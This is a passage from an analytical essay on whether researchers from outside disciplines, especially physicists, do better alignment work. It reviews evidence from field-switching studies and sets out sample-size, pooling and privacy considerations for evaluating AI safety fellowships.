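
| Long-run citations, compared with other papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
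| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The growth came largely from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some of its earlier work did not increase.

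Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields with and without the death of a star scientist, not the average newcomer with the average incumbent, so their results don't show that outsiders do better work than insiders. The deaths determined which subfields became easier to enter, but scientists still decided for themselves whether to enter, and those who did may have been the ones with a good idea ready. Some of their papers might also have appeared in another subfield if the star had lived, in which case science as a whole gained less than the subfield did.

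The results are more useful for deciding whether to make a field easier to enter. Few of the stars had kept people out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH review panel and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that newcomers were reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14% after a star died if few of the star's collaborators sat on review panels, but there was no detectable rise if more of them did. The researchers caution that these last comparisons are only correlations, because the deaths did not determine who sat on the panels.

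"Outsider" also has a much narrower meaning here than in a tally by home discipline. The researchers could identify only authors who were on the faculty of a US medical school or had NIH funding, so a typical newcomer might have been an immunologist who took up a neighbouring question. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be a computer-vision researcher who starts working on interpretability, and a tally by home discipline would count that person as an insider.

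### A contest that anyone could enter

InnoCentive, which posted research problems on behalf of large firms, let in people from much more distant fields, since anyone with internet access could register. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) analysed 166 of its problems, most of which the firms' own scientists had tried and failed to solve. The firms judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them, and the average prize was about $30,000.

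Up to 80,000 people had registered, and 14,659 of them opened the full description of at least one problem. Of these, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won, solving 49 of the problems between them. In one much-cited success, a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem by applying principles of electromagnetism.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and asked how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They report that each step up the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Taken literally, this is a small effect. Going from 1 to 7 would raise a 12% chance of winning to about 14%. But the type of regression they used usually gives changes in probability. If they meant 3.3 percentage points per step, going from 1 to 7 would add about 20 points.

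Either way, the evidence is weak. The effect was significant only at the 10% level, and only 39 winners gave usable responses. Excluding people who had worked in teams raised the *p*-value for distance to 0.11. The ratings were also subjective, and people gave them after the contest. A more objective measure, whether the problem's discipline was among the interests a solver had listed when registering, did not significantly predict who won.

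An open contest has no selection committee, but entrants still select themselves. A chemist might submit a routine attempt at a chemistry problem, while a physicist might submit only if she sees an unusually promising approach. Physicists who entered would then be more likely to win than chemists who entered, even if physicists were no better at chemistry problems overall.

The contest's figures for women show how this can happen. Judging by names, women made up 15.6% of the people who opened a problem, 11.4% of those who submitted a solution and 15.2% of the winners. Women won 1.4 times as often as men among people who submitted (8.0% against 5.7%), but about equally often among people who opened a problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may hold back until they are surer of a solution. If so, the women set themselves a higher bar, which would have the same result as the unequal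 bars in the earlier model.

Only people who had submitted something rated distance, so nobody can run the same check for it. Jeppesen and Lakhani tried to correct for self-selection with a model that first predicts who submits and then who wins. Such a model works well only if it includes something that affects whether people submit but not whether they win. For this, they relied partly on the size of the prize and on whether the firm wanted a working demonstration. But they suggest that both may indicate how hard a problem is, and people are presumably less likely to win on harder problems.

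The firms had also selected the problems. Suppose that half of all problems yield to the field's standard methods, and that an insider has a 50% chance of solving one of these and no chance of solving the others. An outsider with a different method has a 10% chance on any problem. On a new problem, the insider's chance is 25%, so she is the better choice. But if five insiders have already failed, the chance that the standard methods work on that problem falls to 3%, so a sixth insider has a 1.5% chance while the outsider still has 10%. Outsiders could therefore do well on problems like InnoCentive's and still be a poor choice for most research.

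### Lower averages and occasional successes

Moving to a new discipline for a doctorate is closer to what a physicist does when she enters alignment. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply to doctoral programs outside their original discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions, and that those who enrol are less likely to graduate. They are also no more likely to produce exceptional publications or to attract exceptional numbers of citations.

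No outside event determined who switched, so the results still reflect self-selection and the departments' own choices. If departments held equally able switchers to a higher bar, the ones who got in should have done better than other students. They were less likely to finish, so changing discipline may be a larger handicap than the graduation figures suggest. Or the people who apply to switch may be weaker to begin with, and admissions committees notice.

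The studies differ in what people were still free to choose, as well as in how far they moved.

| Study | Distance moved | Result | Selection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | varied, across science and patents | less impact the further people moved | who took up the new subject |
| Borjas and Doran | between fields of mathematics | longer wait for the next paper | abler and more experienced people moved less |
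| Azoulay and colleagues | between narrow subfields of the life sciences | more papers, especially highly cited ones | who chose to enter |
| Jeppesen and Lakhani | varied, by solvers' own ratings | somewhat better chance of winning with distance | which problems people tried and whether they submitted |
| *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* | between disciplines | fewer graduated, no more exceptional work | who applied and whom departments admitted |

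The penalties and the successes are compatible, because a group can have a lower average and still produce more of the best work. Suppose insiders' performance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outsiders average 0.3 lower, but their results vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.25, because an imported method tends to work either very well or not at all. If notable work requires a performance above 3, 27 in 20,000 insiders produce it, compared with 83 in 20,000 outsiders.

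Which figure matters depends on whether an organization pays only for success. InnoCentive's clients paid only for solutions that worked, so a hundred useless entries wasted little more than reading time. An employer who hires one physicist pays her whether or not her method works, and should care more about the average.

But these studies don't establish that people who change discipline have this wider spread. The doctoral study looked for more exceptional work among people who had changed discipline and didn't find it. The deaths of leading scientists produced a clear increase in highly cited papers, but the newcomers hadn't come from distant fields. Some of InnoCentive's solvers had, but the evidence that distance helped them is weak. The best-matched evidence therefore doesn't support recruiting physicists on the grounds that a few will do extraordinary work.

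### How far the results apply to alignment

The penalty for changing fields might be smaller in alignment because the field is young. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, researchers usually attribute the penalty among established scientists to the expertise, contacts and reputation they leave behind. Someone who moves into an old field also faces people with decades of specialist knowledge. If Irving is right that alignment has had only a few thousand person-years of work, its insiders have much less of a head start.

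Most empirical alignment work also depends on ML, where an ML graduate's head start is larger. ML changes quickly, which could help or hurt outsiders. Some of what insiders learned a few years ago is no longer useful, which narrows the gap. But by the time a physicist has spent a year retraining, researchers may have moved on to different models and tools. The mathematicians' longer wait for their next paper would probably set them back more in a field that changes this quickly. The disadvantage may therefore be smaller for a physicist who works on alignment theory than for one who has to learn to run experiments.

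InnoCentive's results may apply to only some alignment problems. The firms could state in two or three pages what a solution had to do, and then check whether a submission did it. Some alignment problems are like this, such as finding an input that makes a given model break a given rule. It is much harder to write a test for whether a training method will keep working on models that don't exist yet.

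It is also unclear whether alignment's insiders have exhausted their standard methods. The invented example above suggests trying an ML graduate first on a problem that few ML researchers have attempted. The case for an outsider is stronger after several capable insiders have failed. A record of those failures would help a funder decide where to look for an outsider, but researchers rarely publish such records.

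One result from the doctoral study could be more encouraging for outsiders. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced their disadvantage in admissions by about three-quarters. The study describes this evidence as suggestive, and applicants who can get such a letter may already know the new field better. But if the letter helps by easing reviewers' doubts about unfamiliar candidates, an able physicist could do much better in alignment applications after one project with an alignment researcher, even if the project taught her little.

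### Hackathons, blind judging and displaced scientists

Hackathons with open entry, such as those Apart Research organises, are probably the closest equivalent to InnoCentive in alignment. They let in people whom a fellowship would reject, or who would never apply to one. There seem to be no published comparisons of entrants from different disciplines, even for the physics event in July 2025.

That event would be a poor test of a physics background in any case, because its theme was physics. If most entrants were physicists, most winners would be too. A better test would give everyone the same problem without hinting at which discipline should solve it. A weekend hackathon also suits people who can start immediately, so it tends to favor ML-fluent outsiders, much as a short fellowship does. Winners on InnoCentive reported spending an average of about 112 hours on their solutions, more than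 a weekend contains, compared with 33 for other solvers.

Judges who can see an entrant's name and affiliation may also be influenced by them. Removing these details would help, but an entry that uses renormalisation (a physicist's technique for relating descriptions of a system at different scales) would still make its author's background fairly clear. For problems that allow it, scoring entries automatically on a hidden test would avoid this. No alignment challenge with blind judging seems to have published its results broken down by entrants' home discipline.

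To make such a comparison, contest organizers would have to ask people for their discipline when they open the problem, before they decide whether to submit. InnoCentive asked about distance only afterwards, so it missed the people who had looked at a problem and given up.

The cuts to US research since 2025 are closer to the Soviet case, since they have displaced scientists who had not planned to leave their fields. In principle, an analyst could follow everyone in two groups of physicists who were similar before the cuts, one that lost its funding and one that didn't. Suppose each group has 2,000 people. In the group that lost funding, 20 enter alignment and three of them do notable work. In the other group, four enter and one does notable work. The cuts would then have brought in about 16 extra people and two extra notable contributors, or one notable contributor for every eight extra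 entrants, compared with one in four among those who entered without losing funding.

The difference between those two rates could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are so small. It would also mean little if the funders had cut the weaker projects first, or if losing a grant hurt people's later work by leaving them short of money and time. If the cuts fell mainly on particular topics or universities, the analyst would need to compare people within the same topic or university. As with the mathematicians, the most able people might be the least likely to move, because another university or an employer in another country would hire them to continue their own research.

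Comparing displaced physicists with displaced neuroscientists would come closer to answering a recruiter's question than a tally of volunteers does, though the two groups might still differ in general ability. Nobody seems to have published the basic data this requires: how many displaced scientists have applied to alignment programs, which disciplines they came from, and what happened to them afterwards.

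## Plan a comparison with the numbers the field has

A fellowship, a funder or an outside analyst could collect most of the missing data with an ordinary application form. Getting enough people is harder, because a single cohort can reveal only a very large gap between disciplines.

### Decisions to make before looking at outcomes

The analyst first has to choose one of the three questions. To estimate the discipline effect, she would compare physicists with people from other fields who had the same underlying scores when they applied. To decide whether a program should admit more physicists, she would compare the physicists and ML graduates who barely got in. To find out whether an idea came from physics, she would read papers instead.

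She should also name the comparison group. Comparing physicists with ML graduates is useful to a program that could fill a place with either. A funder choosing between talks in physics and mathematics departments needs to compare physicists with mathematicians.

The comparison needs a written rule for assigning each person a home discipline, such as the field of the highest degree they had started before first applying to an alignment program. The exact rule matters less than choosing it before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose 3 of 30 physicists have done notable work, and one of the three has a joint degree in physics and computer science. Counting her as a computer scientist would lower the physicists' success rate from 10% to 7%. To reduce bias, two people could sort the applications separately, without seeing any outcomes, and report how often they disagreed.

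The form should record ML fluency at entry separately, for example by asking whether the applicant has trained and analysed a model. The analyst should then report the gap with and without adjusting for fluency. The adjustment removes the benefit of any ML that physicists learned during their doctorates. Among admitted fellows, it can also introduce collider bias, which is one reason to keep the records of rejected applicants.

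The people who judge the later work shouldn't know each person's background. Mentors always do, but an outside panel could score MATS fellows' research plans, or each person's best paper from the two years after applying, with the names removed. Notation may still reveal that an author is a physicist, so panel members could guess each author's field, and the analyst could check whether they guessed better than chance. People who leave alignment should stay in the data, with leaving recorded as their outcome.

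Finally, the analyst should state which result would count against the discipline. For example, a funder might want to recruit more physicists only if physics training improves people's work by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect is below 0.2, the funder should not recruit more physicists.

### How many people it takes

The *power* of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant gap if a gap of a given size really exists. The figures below use 80% power and a 5% two-sided test, which would wrongly report a gap, in one direction or the other, one time in twenty if there were none. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give formulas that lead to these two results:

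- people needed in each of two equal groups = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²
- smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *d* is the gap in standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 30 outsiders and 90 others, a study can detect a gap of about 0.59. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the middle half of mentors' ratings in cohort 9.0 ran from 6.75 to 8.25. That suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the outsiders' average rating would have to be about 0.65 points out of ten higher or lower than the others' for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

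Detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 393 people in each group. If a quarter of fellows are outsiders, it takes 262 outsiders and 785 others, or nearly nine cohorts of 120. A single cohort would give a 16% chance of detecting the gap, and any statistically significant result would be at least 0.41, about twice the true size. Naqvi and colleagues therefore recommend treating published effects as upper bounds. In their field, the median study has 25 participants, and fewer than 1% of studies have enough power to detect a small effect.

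Small cohorts also make it hard to rule out a benefit from a discipline. With 393 people in each group, the confidence interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so an observed gap below 0.06 would rule out a benefit of 0.2. With 30 outsiders and 90 others, it extends 0.41 on either side, and the outsiders would have to do 0.21 worse than the others to rule out the same benefit.

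Rare successes are no easier to study, because distinguishing a 2% rate of notable contributions from a 6% rate takes about 370 people in each group. If the rate were 6% among outsiders and 2% among others, a cohort of 30 outsiders and 90 others would contain about two notable contributors from each group. One more or fewer among the outsiders would change their rate by over three percentage points.

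Larger samples exist, at least in principle. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* compiles more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships. The next table assumes that a quarter of the people in each group are outsiders.

| People compared | Outsiders | Others | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cohort of 120 | 30 | 90 | 0.59 |
| Rated fellows in four MATS cohorts | 92 | 278 | 0.34 |
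| 600 people from nine fellowships | 150 | 450 | 0.26 |
| All summer 2026 applicants to MATS | 551 | 1,652 | 0.14 |

Only the sample in the last row is large enough to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which is another reason to follow rejected applicants. Applicants vary more than fellows, so a standard deviation in that row is a larger absolute difference. The comparison also requires a measure that exists for everyone, such as a score on the same research exercise a year later. Notable contributions would be far too rare to use. In the earlier threshold model, 0.135% of applicants made one, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 17,400 applicants in each group.

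Better measurement can partly make up for having too few people. If only half of the variation in a reviewer's scores reflects real differences in quality, the comparison needs 785 people in each group instead of 393. Averaging the scores of two equally good reviewers who make independent errors lowers the requirement to 589. Paying a second reviewer is probably much cheaper than finding another 196 physicists.

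Other features of a study raise the required number. Testing ten disciplines separately at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false difference if the tests are independent. Using a 0.5% level for each test would prevent most of these errors, but raises the required number from 393 to 666. Fellows who share a mentor may also resemble each other, or have the same harsh marker, so they provide less information than the same number of unconnected people.

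In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 46% of those eligible responded. At that rate, an analyst would need to contact about 850 people in each group to hear from 393, and rejected applicants have less reason to reply. Looking up everyone's papers and jobs in public sources would miss fewer people.

Comparisons near an admission cutoff need even more people, because the analysis has to separate the effect of admission from the closely related effect of the score. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) cites a proof that this takes 2.75 times as many people as a randomised experiment if scores are normally distributed around the cutoff. Analysts usually also discard people far from the cutoff. In data from four education studies, *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, a later working paper, found that cutoff comparisons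 needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised experiment. A fellowship would therefore need thousands of people near its cutoff to detect an effect of 0.2, and more to learn whether physicists benefit more than ML graduates.

### Combining cohorts and programs

Pooling several cohorts gives a larger sample, but it can create a gap between groups that did equally well within each cohort. Suppose an early cohort has 40 outsiders and 40 others, and both groups average 7.0 out of 10. The program then raises its admission standard, and the next cohort has 10 outsiders and 90 others, both averaging 7.6. In the pooled data, outsiders average 7.12 and the others 7.42, only because a larger share of the outsiders came from the lower-scoring cohort.

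The remedy is to calculate the gap within each cohort and then average the gaps, giving more weight to those estimated more precisely. This works if the bar rose equally for everyone, but not if it rose more for outsiders, because the later gap would then include more selection than the earlier one.

MATS may have changed its relative bars in this way. It added some central review in cohort 9.0 and made the process fully central in summer 2026, with the relevance multiplier. Results from before and after that change should be kept separate, but comparing them might help explain outsiders' lead. If the lead grew just after the discount began, and the applicants were otherwise similar, the higher bar would be a more likely explanation than outsiders' training. With cohorts of 120, detecting a change of about 0.4 standard deviations in the lead would take about four cohorts on each side.

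The applicants themselves may change from cohort to cohort. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 for cohort 7.0 to 2,210 for summer 2026. Mentors' average ratings of fellows still stayed between 7.16 and 7.52 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0. Fellows may have been equally good throughout, or mentors may have rated each cohort by the standard of the previous one.

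Measures of success also change between cohorts. The average research-plan score was 78.3 in cohort 7.0 and 79.8 in 8.0, but 2.8 in 9.0 because reviewers switched to a different scale. Ranking people within their own cohort fixes this. Publication counts need a fixed window, such as two years from the start of the fellowship. When MATS counted publications, fellows from cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish and those from 9.0 only six months.

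Pooling programs raises the same problems and some new ones. If most of the physicists come from PIBBSS and most of the ML graduates from MATS, a comparison of disciplines is largely a comparison of fellowships. Only programs with enough people from both groups help separate the effect of discipline from that of the fellowship. The analyst should also count each person once, since *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. The nine programs it covers include some in policy and journalism, where a paper in an ML venue would be a poor measure of success.

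### A published count and nothing else

Most readers will have only a published count. They can still run the threshold model with a range of bars to estimate how large a gap selection alone could produce.

Suppose a newsletter reports that 4 of the 50 physicists who went through alignment fellowships have made notable contributions, compared with 5 of 200 ML graduates. The rates are 8% and 2.5%, so physicists succeeded 3.2 times as often.

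The reader sets the ML graduates' bar at 1.6, roughly the level that MATS's offer rate implies. For physicists, she tries bars from 1.4 to 2.0, because some programs may favour outsiders while others discount their experience. She writes this range down before calculating anything. As in the original model, the ratio produced by selection alone is the ML graduates' admission rate divided by the physicists'.

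| Physicists' bar | Share of physicists admitted | Ratio from selection alone | Observed ratio divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 8.1% | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 1.6 | 5.5% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 | 3.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The observed ratio of 3.2 exceeds all four ratios in the third column. The assumption of a perfect screen is cautious, since noise would shrink the effect of a higher bar. If the range of bars is right, a higher bar can't explain all of the physicists' lead.

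However, the range may be too narrow. A bar of 2.12 would be enough to produce a ratio of 3.2. That seems possible for physicists from distant fields, given how heavily the MATS multiplier discounts their research.

Physicists' ability might also vary more. If its standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1, selection would produce a ratio of 3.3 with the same bar for everyone, and 6.1 with a bar of 2.0 for physicists.

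Chance also matters, because the count has only nine successes. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio is roughly 0.9 to 11.5. The reader should report that selection alone could produce any ratio from 0.7 to 6.1, depending on the bar and the spread, and that the count therefore gives no clear evidence of a discipline effect. If the figures for ML graduates stayed the same, 20 of the 50 physicists would have to succeed for the bottom of the interval to exceed 6.1. Even then, the physicists might have been more able than the ML graduates when they applied.

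If several programs published admission and success rates by discipline, an analyst could try to estimate the bars instead of assuming them. Simoiu and colleagues did this for police searches by assuming that each distribution combines one part that depends on the driver's race and another that depends on the police department. For alignment, one part would depend on the discipline and the other on the program. With two disciplines, the unknowns would outnumber the published rates by two, however many programs took part. With three disciplines, the method would need at least four programs, and the small numbers of people would make the estimates very rough.

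### Applicants' records and reasons not to publish

A useful record would include the applicant's discipline, ML fluency, scores before any discount, the furthest stage reached and any exception to the usual rules. It also has to link repeat applications, or a physicist whom MATS rejected in 2025 and admitted in 2026 could be counted as two people, one rejected and one admitted. About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, but the form didn't ask when.

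The analyses on the MATS site use an ID number for each person and leave out names and other personal details. That is sensible, but it may not be enough to keep people anonymous in such a small field. Plenty of people could identify "a philosopher of biology from Nairobi who applied in 2025", and she may not want her employer to know that she tried to leave.

Small groups in published tables have the same problem. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* leaves out any gender group with fewer than five applicants, yet one of its rows has 25 applicants and one success. If that row described philosophers, anyone who knew the successful one would know that the other 24 had failed. A program could merge fields until every published group has at least five successes and five rejections. This would lose little information, because the 95% interval for a success rate based on one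 success in 25 already runs from 0.7% to 19.5%.

On the application form, programs should ask for permission to track applicants' later work and promise that refusing won't affect the decision. They could then give the names of those who agree to an outside analyst, who would look up their later work, attach the results to the ID numbers and delete the names. Since people who refuse may differ from those who agree, the analyst should report how many refused in each discipline.

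Programs also have a reason to avoid this comparison, because if rejected applicants do as well as fellows, the program will have trouble explaining to its funders what it adds. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reviewed 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. It estimates that such programs have received at least $70 million. According to the review, one organisation, Kairos, raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people. The review also acknowledges that most programs are small and that their staff lack evaluation training and spare time, so the lack of studies needn't mean that anyone is hiding bad results.

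Some groups do publish unflattering findings. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*, an effective altruism group at Yale reported that its interview scores hadn't predicted how its fellows turned out. It admitted only about 15 people in some rounds, so a correlation within such a round had to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. But a student group has less money at stake than a fellowship that pays stipends.

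Funders are in the best position to change this, because they can pay for the follow-up and make publication a condition of the grant. The analyst would publish the plan before the results came in, so that a program couldn't quietly drop a comparison that went badly. A program that published alone might still look worse than competitors that offered only testimonials, so a funder that supports several fellowships could require them all to report on the same date.
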